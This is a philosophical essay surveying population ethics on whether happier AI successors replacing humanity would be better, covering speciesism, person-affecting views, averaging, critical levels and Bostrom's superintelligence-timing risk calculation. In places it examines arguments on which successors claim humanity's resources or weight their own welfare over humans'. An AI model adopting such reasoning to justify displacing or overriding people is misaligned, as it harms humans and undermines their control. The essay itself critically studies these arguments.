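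Species membership most closely matches the distinction that opponents of replacement want to make. But a woman whose body is failing might have her brain emulated, creating an upload that remembers her childhood and loves her children. If human welfare is given 10,000 times the weight of other welfare, the upload's welfare would count for one ten-thousandth as much as the woman's did the day before.

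The altered descendants are just as awkward for the rule. If each generation edits a few genes, there will eventually be people who couldn't have children with anyone alive today. At some point, the rule has to place parents inside the species and their child outside it. The parents' welfare would then count 10,000 times as much as the child's, although they differ by a few genes. A weight that fell gradually as beings became less like us would avoid this sudden drop, and Hendrycks's eigenism has a weight of roughly that sort.

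Living tissue is a worse candidate, because a mouse would get the full human weight and someone could still grow super-beneficiaries out of biological neurons. The rule also conflicts with Shulman and Bostrom's Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. A companion principle covers beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Both principles seem right. If two toothaches feel exactly the same, it would be strange to count one as worse because it occurs in a carbon-based being.

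These principles don't require treating all digital minds like humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and that we may have different duties to very different beings. But they deny that such differences justify giving less to a being whose needs are morally weightier than ours.

Giving the extra weight to persons avoids the problems with uploads and descendants. It would also offer some protection against a future full of tiny, blissful minds that are unaware that they exist, but none against successors as self-aware as we are. Newborn babies would get the lower weight.

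### The charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer has long argued that favouring our own species is a prejudice like racism. Speciesism here means giving more weight to the interests of humans than to the equal interests of other beings. Jaquet's *What's Wrong with Speciesism* illustrates this with Hugh, a human who enjoys Chopin, and Pete, a pig who enjoys wallowing in mud. Even if the music is as good for Hugh as the mud is for Pete, a speciesist gives Hugh's enjoyment more weight because Hugh is human.

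Singer argues that we should give equal consideration to like interests, whoever has them. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, came to doubt this argument after long accepting it. In Jaquet's reconstruction, the objection is that "like" can mean two things. If like interests are those that matter equally to the welfare of those who have them, the principle seems false. Many people think an innocent prisoner's suffering should count for more than the equal suffering of a prisoner justly punished for a horrible crime. If like interests are instead those that are similar in every morally relevant way, the principle is plainly true, but a speciesist can accept it and add that being human is morally relevant.

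Singer replied that utilitarians can justify punishing the guilty, since punishment deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, and he seems to be right, because the question was whether the guilty prisoner's misery is less bad, and deterrence has no bearing on that. Singer's principle also conflicts with the belief that parents should give their own child's interests extra weight. And because the principle is just the negation of the speciesist's claim, it can't be used to refute that claim. Singer has to assume equality between kinds, just as Harsanyi has to assume impartiality.

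Jaquet offers a different argument against speciesism. We can learn nothing about a being's mind from some features of its body, such as eye colour or skin colour. Almost everyone agrees that these merely biological features should not affect how much a being's interests count, and Jaquet argues that species membership is also merely biological. This argument is more persuasive than Singer's because it starts from judgements that most speciesists share. It would also seem to rule out giving extra weight to beings because they are made of living tissue, at least where the tissue makes no difference to the mind. A defender of the extra weight could reply that human minds differ from artificial ones, but the weight would then belong to all minds of a certain sort, including any artificial minds of that sort.

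The bioethicist Julian Savulescu similarly objects that species is an arbitrary matter of chromosomes and interbreeding. He asks us to imagine discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't care much, which suggests that biology isn't what matters. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that people care about the everyday concept of a human being, which is older than genetics and already carries moral significance. The silicon people would count as human in this sense, so the example does not show that being human is irrelevant.

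This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it makes the human weight less useful against replacement. If silicon people are human in the everyday sense, uploads may well be too, and uploads are easy to copy. If each copy had a weight of 10,000 and needed a fraction of the resources a biological human needs, a billion copies of one happy upload would outweigh the biological humans as easily as unweighted successors outweigh unweighted humans. The everyday concept might exclude software without a body, but its defenders would have to explain why.

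The essay *It's OK to be biased towards humans* shows how hard it is to favour humans for their species alone. It argues that preferring humans needs no justification and is nothing to be ashamed of. But it later says that "human" really means having certain "people-y qualities", which some animals have and friendly, artistic aliens might have too. Many readers will sympathise with that, but it is no longer a preference for a species, and a friendly, artistic successor could satisfy it.

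### Williams on the human prejudice

Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, defended our preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought there was no neutral point of view from which humans could be more important than other beings. For him it was enough, as Grau quotes him, that "human beings matter more to us".

Williams thought his critics were in no better position if they said we should care about rationality or self-consciousness instead. If these qualities count because they matter to us, then being human counts for the same reason. If they are supposed to be better regardless of what anyone cares about, the critics are imagining that our abilities are "being cheered on by the universe". He also noticed that racists usually back up their preferences with false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason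 by itself. Savulescu objects that racists could have skipped the false claims. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and never took this difference to prove that the preference for humans isn't a prejudice.

The best reply to Williams, which Savulescu also makes, appeals to suffering. A toothache is bad for whoever has it, and we can see that without imagining an approving universe. Williams's argument seems stronger against people who think intelligence or culture deserves extra weight than against utilitarians, who need to claim only that welfare is good for whoever has it.

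Williams's second argument was against the idea of an impartial observer who feels everyone's suffering equally. He said that anyone who really took on all that suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that he forgot to include happiness. Grau thinks he left it out to keep the case simple, and that no amount of joy would console a sane person who felt all the world's pain. That may be true, but a utilitarian doesn't need the observer. In the argument about the two coin tosses, nobody has to feel what both Ann and Bob feel.

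Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that removing our prejudices, or removing us, would improve the universe. He suspected that people who reject the human prejudice would have to collaborate with the aliens. Those who resisted would be acting from loyalty to their species, as a people might resist a conqueror who wanted to absorb them.

Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever decide that only our removal would prevent much greater injustice and misery. But if that were so, he thinks we should side with what is right and not with our tribe. Savulescu says that self-interest might justify resisting, but Grau points out that Williams had asked whether resistance could be *morally* justified. Singer's answer is at least consistent, and anyone who accepts the argument for replacement ought to give the same one.

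Even if Williams is right, his defence does not supply a human weight for the utilitarian formula. He says only that humans matter more to us. Jaquet calls this kind of view indexical speciesism, on which humans have no higher status than other beings but owe one another special consideration as members of the same species. The weight then depends on who is judging, as with loyalties to family or friends. Williams also doesn't say how large the weight should be, and Grau says he isn't trying to settle how much being human counts for, or when. The size of the weight may not matter much for ordinary choices between a human and an animal, but in the argument for replacement, a weight of 500 and a weight of 5,000 lead to opposite conclusions.

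### Kagan's modal personism

Kagan suspects that most of us aren't speciesists. In a lecture described in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he used the example of Superman. Superman belongs to another species, but nobody thinks he matters less. This suggests that we give extra weight to persons, whatever their species.

But most people also think that a severely impaired human matters more than an animal with the same mental abilities. To explain this, Kagan proposes modal personism, the view that a being gets extra weight if it is, or could have been, a person. A man whose brain was damaged before birth could have been a person if he had developed differently, but an ordinary dog could not.

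DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares this to a missed kick in American football. We regret a near miss more than a wild one, but the team gets no points for either. He also describes two infants born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. The first lacks them because of an accident in the womb. The second lacks them because of its genes, and we may suppose that it could not have existed with different ones. Modal personism implies that the first infant has a higher status than the second, which is hard to believe.

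Another problem is that Kagan's official definition leaves out healthy newborns, because they aren't persons yet but can still become persons. An infant without a functioning brain would then have a higher status than a healthy one, which McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, finds impossible to believe. Kagan could include beings that still have the potential to become persons, but then a late foetus might matter more than a severely impaired adult. And if scientists learned to turn dogs into persons by altering their genes, every ordinary dog would qualify.

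Kagan has some possible replies. He allows that modal personhood comes in degrees, and that a being with much higher actual abilities may matter more than a modal person. He also suggests that near misses might matter in other parts of ethics, which would make the view less of a special exemption for humans. Adam Roberts, in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone will find a rationale beyond intuition, and Kagan says he isn't confident that the view can be defended.

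Whether he succeeds hardly matters for the question of replacement, though, because modal personism does not rank humans above artificial persons. It was meant to explain why impaired humans outrank animals. It gives Superman full weight, and it would give a self-conscious successor the same. The view might even give full weight to simpler machines. If the possibility of altering a dog's genes is enough to make the dog a modal person, then a simple, blissful program that one software update could turn into a person has at least as good a claim.

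### Ranking beings by mental capacity

Another approach gives more moral weight to beings with greater mental capacities. Kagan defended a view of this kind in a 2019 book about animals. One of its central claims, as Lloyd (2021) describes it in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, is that a harm to a typical human is worse than an equally severe harm to a lower animal, other things equal. Lloyd disputes the thought experiments Kagan uses to support this, but many people find the claim itself attractive.

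Giving more weight to beings with greater mental capacities is dangerous for anyone hoping to protect humanity. Suppose that a dog has a weight of 0.1 and a human has a weight of 1. A successor whose capacities exceed ours by as much as ours exceed a dog's might then have a weight of 10. It would be a super-patient as well as a super-beneficiary. Humans would do worse than under plain total utilitarianism, because each replacement in Hong's sequence would gain 10,000 instead of 1,000.

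The ranking would also apply among humans, unless something prevented it. Savulescu thinks moral status comes in degrees, and he grants on this basis that "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". Many people would take that as a reason to reject the view, whatever it implied about artificial successors.

Moral status may also affect what others are permitted to do to us. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, discusses the fear that beings with a higher moral status than persons would leave ordinary humans less protected from being harmed for others' benefit. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had questioned whether such beings are possible and whether their existence would harm us, but Douglas argues that Buchanan's response fails. Shulman and Bostrom report Nicholas Agar's conclusion that humans have a moral reason, at least relative to humans, to oppose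 creating posthumans who might surpass us in moral status.

One could instead cap moral status at the "full moral status" that humans already have. Such a cap need not be arbitrary. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) holds that a being's status rises only when it becomes entitled to a new type of consideration. If scientists gave some chimpanzees the autonomy and practical rationality of adult humans, and if those capacities are the basis of human rights, the chimpanzees would gain those rights. On this view, further intelligence need not raise anyone's status, just as voters don't get a second vote when they grow older.

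Still, there could be a further threshold that we haven't reached. A chimpanzee presumably has no idea of the respect that humans think they owe one another, and we might be equally unable to imagine what a much greater mind would be owed. Even if there is no such threshold, a ceiling would only give humans and successors the same weight. We would then be using the plain sum again, in which successors already come out ahead by a thousand to one.

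### Successors with weights of their own

Successors might ask why a human's welfare should count 10,000 times as much as theirs. A human might answer that it just does, and that successors should use the same weights in their own decisions. This answer requires some fact about humans that a successor could recognise as a reason. Rationality and self-consciousness don't qualify, because the successors have them too, and a successor has no more reason to value human chromosomes than we would have to value its processor. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. It need not be as cruel, but its defender seems to be in a similar position, claiming a privilege that those outside the group have no reason to grant.

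A human influenced by Williams would instead answer that every kind may favour its own. This is easier to defend to a successor, but it lets the successors multiply their own welfare by 10,000. They would then count each replacement as a loss of 1 and a gain of 10,000,000. Humans who had defended the rule could resist, but they couldn't accuse the successors of breaking it. How well the rule protected humanity would depend on which side had more power.

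If each side gave its own welfare more weight, both could also end up worse off, as in Parfit's example of two parents who each favour their own child. Suppose that humans own computer chips worth 1 unit of welfare to humans and 1,000 to successors, and that successors own farmland worth 1 unit to successors and 1,000 to humans. If each side multiplies its own welfare by 10,000, neither will give its property away, because its own loss counts for 10,000 and the other side's gain for only 1,000. Yet if both gave their property away, each would gain 999 units. Both sides would want to trade, but only if each could trust the other to hand over its property.

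## Counting only people who exist already or will exist anyway

Nobody has made any successors yet, and many people think there is nothing wrong with declining to make a happy being. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in a slogan, which Greaves quotes: "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If he is right, the happiness that successors would have is no reason to build them, however great that happiness would be. Theories based on this idea are called person-affecting views, because they count an outcome as better only if it is better for someone.

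The slogan has support unrelated to AI. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, observes that when a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, nobody is worse off, so their decision seems to have no victim and perhaps isn't wrong. Thornley also describes the opposite intuition, that a new life could contain all the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives good. Most people who like the slogan make an exception for misery, since creating someone who will only suffer does seem to make things worse. Philosophers call the combination of the slogan and this exception the procreation asymmetry.

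### Present, actual and necessary people

The simplest person-affecting views shrink C, the set of beings whose welfare enters the sum. Greaves describes three ways to do this and gives a counterexample to each.

On presentism, only people alive now count. This implies that a future in which everyone who lives after our deaths is in bliss is no better than one in which they are all in torment, which is absurd. Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of presentism.

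Under actualism, everyone who ever lives counts, but people who merely could have lived do not. The ranking of futures therefore depends on what we do. If we replace future humans with successors, only the successors' welfare counts, not that of the humans who would have lived instead. If we don't, only the humans' welfare counts. Whichever future we chose would then look better to us than the other.

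On necessitarianism, the people who count are those who will exist whichever option we choose. This is the most useful version against replacement, because a successor whose existence is up to us drops out of the sum. But the ranking of two options can then depend on a third, as in this example, which follows the pattern of Greaves's counterexample:

| Option | Human's welfare | Successor's welfare |
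|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 100 |
| C | 10 | never made |

If A and B are the only options, the successor will exist either way, so B ranks higher, by 110 to 21. Adding C makes the successor's existence depend on our choice, so its welfare no longer counts and A ranks above B, by 11 to 10. Nobody would choose C, yet its availability reverses the order of A and B, as the car park did for the town choosing between a library and a swimming pool.

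Some theorists count harms instead. They hold that a person suffers harm to the extent that another available option would have been better for them, and that the best outcome is the one with the least total harm. People who never exist suffer no harm, so this view gives no reason to create a happy successor. But suppose engineers could give a successor a welfare of either 900 or 1,000. Creating it with 900 would do 100 units of harm, and creating nobody would do none, so the theory ranks creating nobody above creating a very happy being. Greaves adds that the basic theory ranks any two futures with entirely different people as equally good. A future full of humans would then be no better than a future full of successors.

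### Why different populations must be incomparable

Hong calls a person-affecting view strong if one world can be better or worse than another only when it is better or worse for some person. A strong view blocks his sequence of replacements at the first step. The ten new successors do not exist in the original world, and Hong assumes that existing is not better than, worse than or as good as never existing for anyone. So the replacement makes nobody better off.

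It is tempting to conclude that the worlds before and after the replacement are equally good. Hong shows that this can't be right by comparing three populations:

- The first contains 100 humans.
- The second contains 99 humans and ten successors, one of whom is called Super Siri.
- The third is just like the second, except that Super Siri has 100 times more welfare.

The third population is better than the second, because it is better for Super Siri and worse for nobody. If the second were as good as the first, the third would have to be better than the first too. But a strong view rules this out, because nobody is better off in the third than in the first, where Super Siri doesn't exist. The first two populations must therefore be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

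Thornley illustrates incomparability with ice cream. Mint choc chip may be better than plain mint, while neither is comparable with pistachio. If plain mint and pistachio were equally good, adding chocolate chips to the mint would make it better than pistachio, but it doesn't because the two are incomparable.

Incomparability means that nobody can argue for replacing humanity on the grounds that the outcome would be better. Narveson called it "a matter of taste" whether there should be more or fewer people, and living humans may strongly prefer to have human grandchildren. This is probably the best argument for a strong view. Hong concedes that, of the views he surveys before proposing his own, only strong person-affecting views resist his argument. But they imply only that replacement is not better, and he wanted a theory on which it is worse.

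Incomparability also extends to cases where one population is obviously better. Suppose that adding one person would turn everyone else's life from bliss into hell. Greaves points out that the populations with and without that person are incomparable on the fully general view, because they differ by one member. For the same reason, the view can fail to condemn murder. Hong imagines a world where only Alice exists and another where someone kills Alice to produce Bob. On the strongest version of the view, these worlds are incomparable because Bob exists in only one of them.

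The philosopher Ralf Bader limits incomparability to populations of different sizes. This leaves many of the bad cases in place and seems to weaken the protection for humans. Bader's view still blocks Hong's sequence, because trading one human for ten successors changes the number of people. But trading one human for one much happier successor does not, and Bader's theory is a form of utilitarianism for populations of equal size, so this replacement would presumably count as an improvement.

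### The non-identity problem

The usual reason for wanting a weaker view is what Parfit called the non-identity problem, which also underlies Shiller's example of cheap fuel. Hong presents it with a numerical example in which we can conserve or exploit the environment, and our choice determines which people are born later.

| | Present people | Future population A | Future population B |
|---|---|---|---|
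| Conserve | 100 | never born | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | never born |

As with the cheap fuel, exploiting leaves nobody worse off, because the people in population A would not have been born if we had conserved. On a strong view, exploiting is therefore not worse than conserving, but most people think we should conserve.

A weak person-affecting view can agree with them, because it treats benefits to particular people as only one dimension of value. Total welfare can be another, and conserving produces a total of 200 against 160. But counting total welfare also restores the case for successors. Hong concludes that a weak view implies at most that each replacement fails to improve the world in one respect, so it could still be better overall.

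A simple formula shows how hard it is to avoid this. Suppose we add to total welfare a bonus of k for each unit of welfare that goes to people who exist either way. Conserving then scores 200 + 100k and exploiting scores 160 + 110k, so conserving wins only if k is less than 4. Now suppose that someone kills a human who would otherwise have had a welfare of 1 and uses the resources for ten new successors. Total welfare rises by 999, and the lost bonus is k. The killing therefore makes the outcome worse only if k is greater than 999, but with k that high, we should exploit the environment. No single value of k gives the answer that most opponents of replacement want in both cases. A more complicated formula might, but we would need some reason for treating the two cases differently.

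Thornley draws a related distinction between narrow and wide person-affecting views. Suppose we must create either Amy, whose life would be barely good (welfare 1), or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (welfare 100). Narrow views permit us to create either one, while wide views require us to create Bobby. Wide views fit most people's judgement about the environment, but if Amy is a human child and Bobby is an artificial successor, they require us to create the successor. A couple might still be free to create nobody, but they would not be free to have a human child instead of a happier machine.

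The same problem seems to affect one of the most ambitious person-affecting theories. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* offers an account that solves the non-identity problem and avoids the conclusion that a vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a small population of excellent ones. Greaves explains that it does so by matching people in one outcome with counterparts in another. If someone's counterpart would have had a better life, the difference can count as a harm. This supports the judgement that exploiting the environment is worse. But if future humans can have successors as their counterparts, a human with a welfare of 1 would count as greatly harmed whenever a successor could have had 100.

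Narrow views are safer for humanity, and Thornley notes that a growing number of philosophers accept what they imply about Amy and Bobby. He thinks they run into trouble when we add the option of creating both Amy and Bobby with a welfare of 10. There are three things a narrow view could imply:

- We may still create Amy alone at 1. But creating both would be better for Amy, and would only add another good life.
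- We may create both at 10. But then we may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 just to add somebody with a mediocre life.
- We may create only Bobby. But then a new option that we are not allowed to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Defenders can accept the last of these implications and argue that what we owe people depends on what else we could have done for them. On this view, Amy has a complaint about getting 1 if she could have had 10. Thornley answers that her complaint might be a reason to give her 10, but is no reason to create Bobby instead, since creating him does nothing for her. His answer seems right, but this implication is not obviously worse than those of rival theories.

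Wide views have a different difficulty when decisions come one at a time. Suppose that parents have already had a human child and can now make a much happier successor. If it would have been wrong to end up with only the human child in a single decision, it may now be wrong for them not to make the successor, although their childless neighbours have no such duty. Thornley considers two ways out, neither of them attractive. The theory could permit in two steps what it forbids in one, or it could count having the first child as wrong.

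### Before and after successors exist

Even if a person-affecting view protects humanity today, it may stop doing so once successors exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that the complications from such views then "drop away". A two-stage example shows this, assuming that we add up the welfare of everyone who exists whatever we choose.

At the first stage, 100 humans share 100 units of resources, and each has a welfare of 10. Engineers offer to build one successor. It would need hardly any resources and would discover cures that raise each human's welfare to 12. Whether the successor exists is up to the humans, so its own welfare doesn't count. Building it raises the humans' total welfare from 1,000 to 1,200, so they build it.

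At the second stage, the successor exists whatever anyone does, so its welfare counts in full. It can use extra resources to think faster, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that gains from speed are especially relevant to person-affecting views because they go to an individual who already exists. Suppose each unit of resources gives a human 12 units of welfare and the successor 12,000. Giving all the resources to the successor produces 1,200,000 units of welfare, while leaving them with the humans produces little more than 1,200. The theory now requires the humans to give up everything, although they made the successor purely for their own benefit.

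Humans who foresee that the successor would end up harming them could refuse to build it, and Shulman and Bostrom agree that a person-affecting view can support a duty to refuse. But this duty offers no protection if someone builds the successor anyway, by mistake or to replace humanity. It also fails if the harm comes late enough, because building digital minds, like burning cheap fuel, would change which people are born later. Humans who lose their resources in 200 years' time would never have been born if we had refused, so we would have no duty to refuse for their sake and could build the successor for the cures it would bring us.

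Humans could try to close the loophole by declaring that only people alive before the first successor will ever count. But then the successor's agony would not count, simply because of when it was created, and human children born later would not count either. Nozick's couple used similar reasoning when they proposed to dispose of their extra child.

Copying may also make it unclear who is new. If a woman uploads her mind and makes a thousand copies, the copies might be new people, whose happiness gives us no reason to make them. Or they might all be continuations of the woman, in which case making them could hugely benefit someone who already exists. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views either inherit the problems of their rivals or turn out to be "not so person-affecting after all".

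### Future humans have no advantage over future successors

Necessitarianism handles violent replacement well when the successors don't yet exist. In *Suboptimal Paradise*, killing everyone makes things worse because it deprives existing people of wonderful lives, and the happiness of their replacements doesn't count.

But humanity's future consists mostly of people who do not exist yet. Hong objects that a person-affecting view gives us no more reason to create a human than to create a successor. If humans slowly stop having children and raise artificial ones instead, as Shiller proposes, the view provides no objection on behalf of the humans who are never born. It counts only effects on the living. Some people would be heartbroken to have no grandchildren, and their grief would count, but not for much if artificial grandchildren consoled them.

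Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, imagines that the Earth will be vaporised next year, killing everyone painlessly, unless each living person endures a period of suffering slightly worse for them than a painless death. If they endure it, humanity will continue for a thousand generations, and most of those lives will be good. On an obvious reading of Narveson's slogan, the living should accept annihilation. Thomas notes that intuitions about extinction differ sharply, so not everyone will see this as a refutation. But someone who adopted a person-affecting view to preserve humanity should find it alarming.

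There might be other reasons to want humanity to continue, such as the value of its art and science. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that these reasons may not be enough if adding happy people is neutral. He uses three outcomes involving a woman called Afryea and a man called Beom-seok:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
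| 1 | 5 | never exists |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Outcome 3 is better than outcome 2, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. But outcome 3 can't be better than outcome 1, because it only adds a happy person. So outcome 2 can't be better than outcome 1 either, even though it benefits Afryea and its only other difference is an added person, which is supposed to be neutral. The addition has cancelled out the benefit to Afryea. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", and Mogensen warns that the neutrality of future lives could cancel out the other benefits of human survival in the same way.

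Greedy neutrality also helps person-affecting theorists answer the objection that the procreation asymmetry makes extinction desirable, because the few miserable people in any future would count against it while the many happy people would not count in its favour. Mogensen replies that this assumes something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. A similar table shows that anyone who accepts the asymmetry has good reason to deny this assumption, as several philosophers have, including Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel. Happy lives can cancel bad things as well as good things, so the asymmetry need not favour either extinction or survival.

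The outcome would be no better if the successors adopted the view. They would have to count existing humans equally, but would have no reason to help them have children except to please the humans already alive.

### Gambling on AI for the sake of people now alive

If only existing people count, an AI that could greatly extend their lives might be worth a large risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how large. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, a launch increases life expectancy as long as

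(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day. The limit depends heavily on how much life a success would add, and would be 33% if people gained only 20 extra years.

Waiting can be better than launching at once, because researchers could use the time to make the AI safer. Suppose that an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the best wait is then a little over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Another year would reduce it by roughly two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die while waiting, and most of them would have been saved by a launch. In his more detailed models, it is often best to develop the technology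 quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

Bostrom leaves out digital minds and future generations, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He notes that his 2003 work took the opposite perspective. If all future lives count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction. So someone who stops counting future lives in order to save humanity from replacement may accept a much greater risk of human extinction.

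In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected fraction of humanity that would die. The inequality then also implies that it would be better to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. This seems monstrous. The problem comes from adding up welfare across living people rather than from ignoring the unborn, and a person-affecting theorist could avoid it by forbidding the killing.

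Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper ignores future generations and most of what people actually want. He expects that an average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not accept even 1%. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Requiring consent would be a separate limit on what people may do, and someone with a person-affecting view could accept it.

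A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a different objection: if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another objection was that the calculation leaves out much of what people value. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he sees it as one possible part of a more complex view, or as one caucus in a "moral parliament". This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but in making it he concedes that the stance needs other principles to limit it.

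Another commenter argued that focusing on existing people matches what most of us care about. Birth rates are falling, politics is mostly about the living, and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that people do not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is some evidence that concern for the distant future is weak, though people who have few children may still want humanity to continue.

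A person-affecting view also counts living people's concern for the future, which can change Bostrom's limit. Suppose that someone values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The inequality becomes (1 − x) × 2,800 > 1,440, and the limit falls from 97% to about 49%, so even this person would accept a nearly even chance of ending humanity.

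## Changing how individual welfare adds up

A person-affecting view leaves most future beings out of the calculation. Someone who would rather count everyone, and count humans and successors by the same rule, can still change how they combine individual welfare. They could average it instead of summing it, or apply a function (the f in the formula) to each life's welfare before summing.

Suppose the same resources could support either one human with a welfare of 100 or ten successors with a welfare of 10,000 each. The proportions match the earlier sequence of replacements, with every welfare level multiplied by 100. On the total view, the human's welfare counts for 100 and the successors' combined welfare for 100,000. To protect humanity, a modification has to reverse that ranking.

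### The average view

The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. It ranks the successors above humanity because their average welfare is 10,000, compared with 100 for humans. In a population of 100 such humans, replacing one with ten successors raises the average from 100 to about 1,008.

In one respect, averaging is worse for humans than adding. The total view counts against a happy human life only when resources are scarce, but the average view can do so even when they are plentiful. Suppose that 1,000 successors exist with an average welfare of 10,000, and that there are enough spare resources for a happy human to live without making anyone else worse off. Her life would make the world better on the total view but worse on the average view, because it would lower the average to about 9,990.

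Averaging also leads to what Greaves and others call the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding lives not worth living can be better than adding lives worth living. Adding 100 happy humans to the 1,000 successors would lower the average to 9,100, while adding one being in torment, with a welfare of −10,000, would lower it only to about 9,980. On the average view, adding the being in torment is therefore better.

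Some people seem to think this way, at least at first. Mogensen reports a survey in which non-philosophers compared concrete populations and tended to approve of adding miserable people when this raised average welfare. They leaned against the idea when researchers asked about it in the abstract.

### Prioritarian curves and caps

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They apply a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, to each person's welfare and add up the results. With the square root, the human counts for 10 and each successor for 100, so the successors outrank the human by 1,000 to 10.

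The curve does help humans who compete with existing successors for a benefit of a fixed size. Raising a human's welfare from 100 to 144 adds 2 to the total value, while giving the same 44 units to a successor adds only about 0.2. But if providing those 44 units to the human takes 44% of the resources needed to support a human, the same resources could support four new successors, which would add 400.

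Prioritarianism is more useful against replacement when the successors might have bad lives. Mogensen points out that on this view a bad life takes away more value than an equally good life adds. (Negative numbers have no real square root, so the curve needs a separate, steeper part below zero.) If the successors had an even chance of a welfare of 10,000 or −10,000, the total view would be indifferent to creating them, but a prioritarian would oppose it. This objection would disappear once engineers could be confident that the successors would be happy.

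A cap is a more drastic curve that counts welfare in full up to the best level a human can reach, say 100, and ignores anything above that. Each successor then counts for 100, so the ten successors together outweigh the human by 1,000 to 100. A cap would solve the problem of Nozick's utility monster, but not the problem of successors that need few resources and are easy to copy. It would favour humans only if each successor used more resources than a human does. It also implies that nothing of value is lost when a successor's welfare falls from 10,000 to 100, which is hard to believe.

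### Critical levels

The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's welfare before adding. A new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. In the example, the human outranks the successors only if

100 − c > 10 × (10,000 − c)

which simplifies to c > 11,100. The table shows what happens on the way there.

| Critical level | One human | Ten successors | Best option, if creating nobody scores 0 |
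|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | successors |
| 150 | −50 | 98,500 | successors |
| 10,500 | −10,400 | −5,000 | nobody |
| 11,100 | −11,000 | −11,000 | nobody |
| 12,000 | −11,900 | −20,000 | nobody |

A critical level high enough to reverse the ranking is higher than the successors' own welfare. Every life then counts as a loss, so extinction ranks above both outcomes, and the human ranks above the ten successors only because one human's loss is smaller than their combined loss. A level between 100 and 10,000 is no safer, because a happy human life then makes the world worse while a successor's life makes it better.

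Parfit (2016) describes a milder version, on which lives that are worth living but below the critical level are intrinsically neither good nor bad. With a critical level of 12,000, neither the human nor the successors would add any value. Extinction would no longer be best, but it would be no worse than a world full of happy people.

Successors could instead have a critical level of their own. If the human level were 0, the human would rank higher with any successor level above 9,990. Some economists have proposed different critical levels for different species. Mogensen explains that, on their view, the critical level is supposed to reflect the value of a long, unified life, so it should be lower for animals with less sense of their own past and future, and zero for those that live only in the present. By this reasoning, a successor that remembers and plans as we do should have the same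 level as a human, and a simple, blissful mind should have a lower one. Setting a level that high for successors alone would be another way of giving humans extra weight, and the level would have to rise whenever the successors became happier.

### Hurka's variable value view

Many people would think it more worthwhile to add a happy person to a world of ten people than to a world of 100 billion. *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) sets out principles to capture this thought. In the version that Greaves presents, the value of an outcome is its average welfare multiplied by g(n), which depends on the population size, n. Each new person raises g(n) by less than the one before, and g(n) never passes a fixed ceiling. The view therefore behaves like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large.

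For example, let g(n) be 1,000n / (1,000 + n), which has a ceiling of 1,000. The value of an outcome then works out as

V = total welfare ÷ (1 + n/1,000)

One human is worth about 99.9 and ten successors are worth about 99,010, so replacement is still an improvement.

Now suppose that some successors already exist and that we could add a happy human without making anyone worse off. Adding her raises V by about 1 if there are ten successors, but lowers it by about 9 if there are eleven and by about 2,450 if there are 1,000. Her life is equally good in each case, but V depends more on average welfare as the number of successors grows, and adding her lowers the average.

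Tarsney and Thomas show that this holds in general. The background population is everyone whose existence and welfare do not depend on the choice at hand. When it is large enough, a variable value view ranks the options much as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at the background population's average welfare. If the background population consists of a vast number of successors with welfare of 10,000, keeping a human with welfare of 100 counts as a loss.

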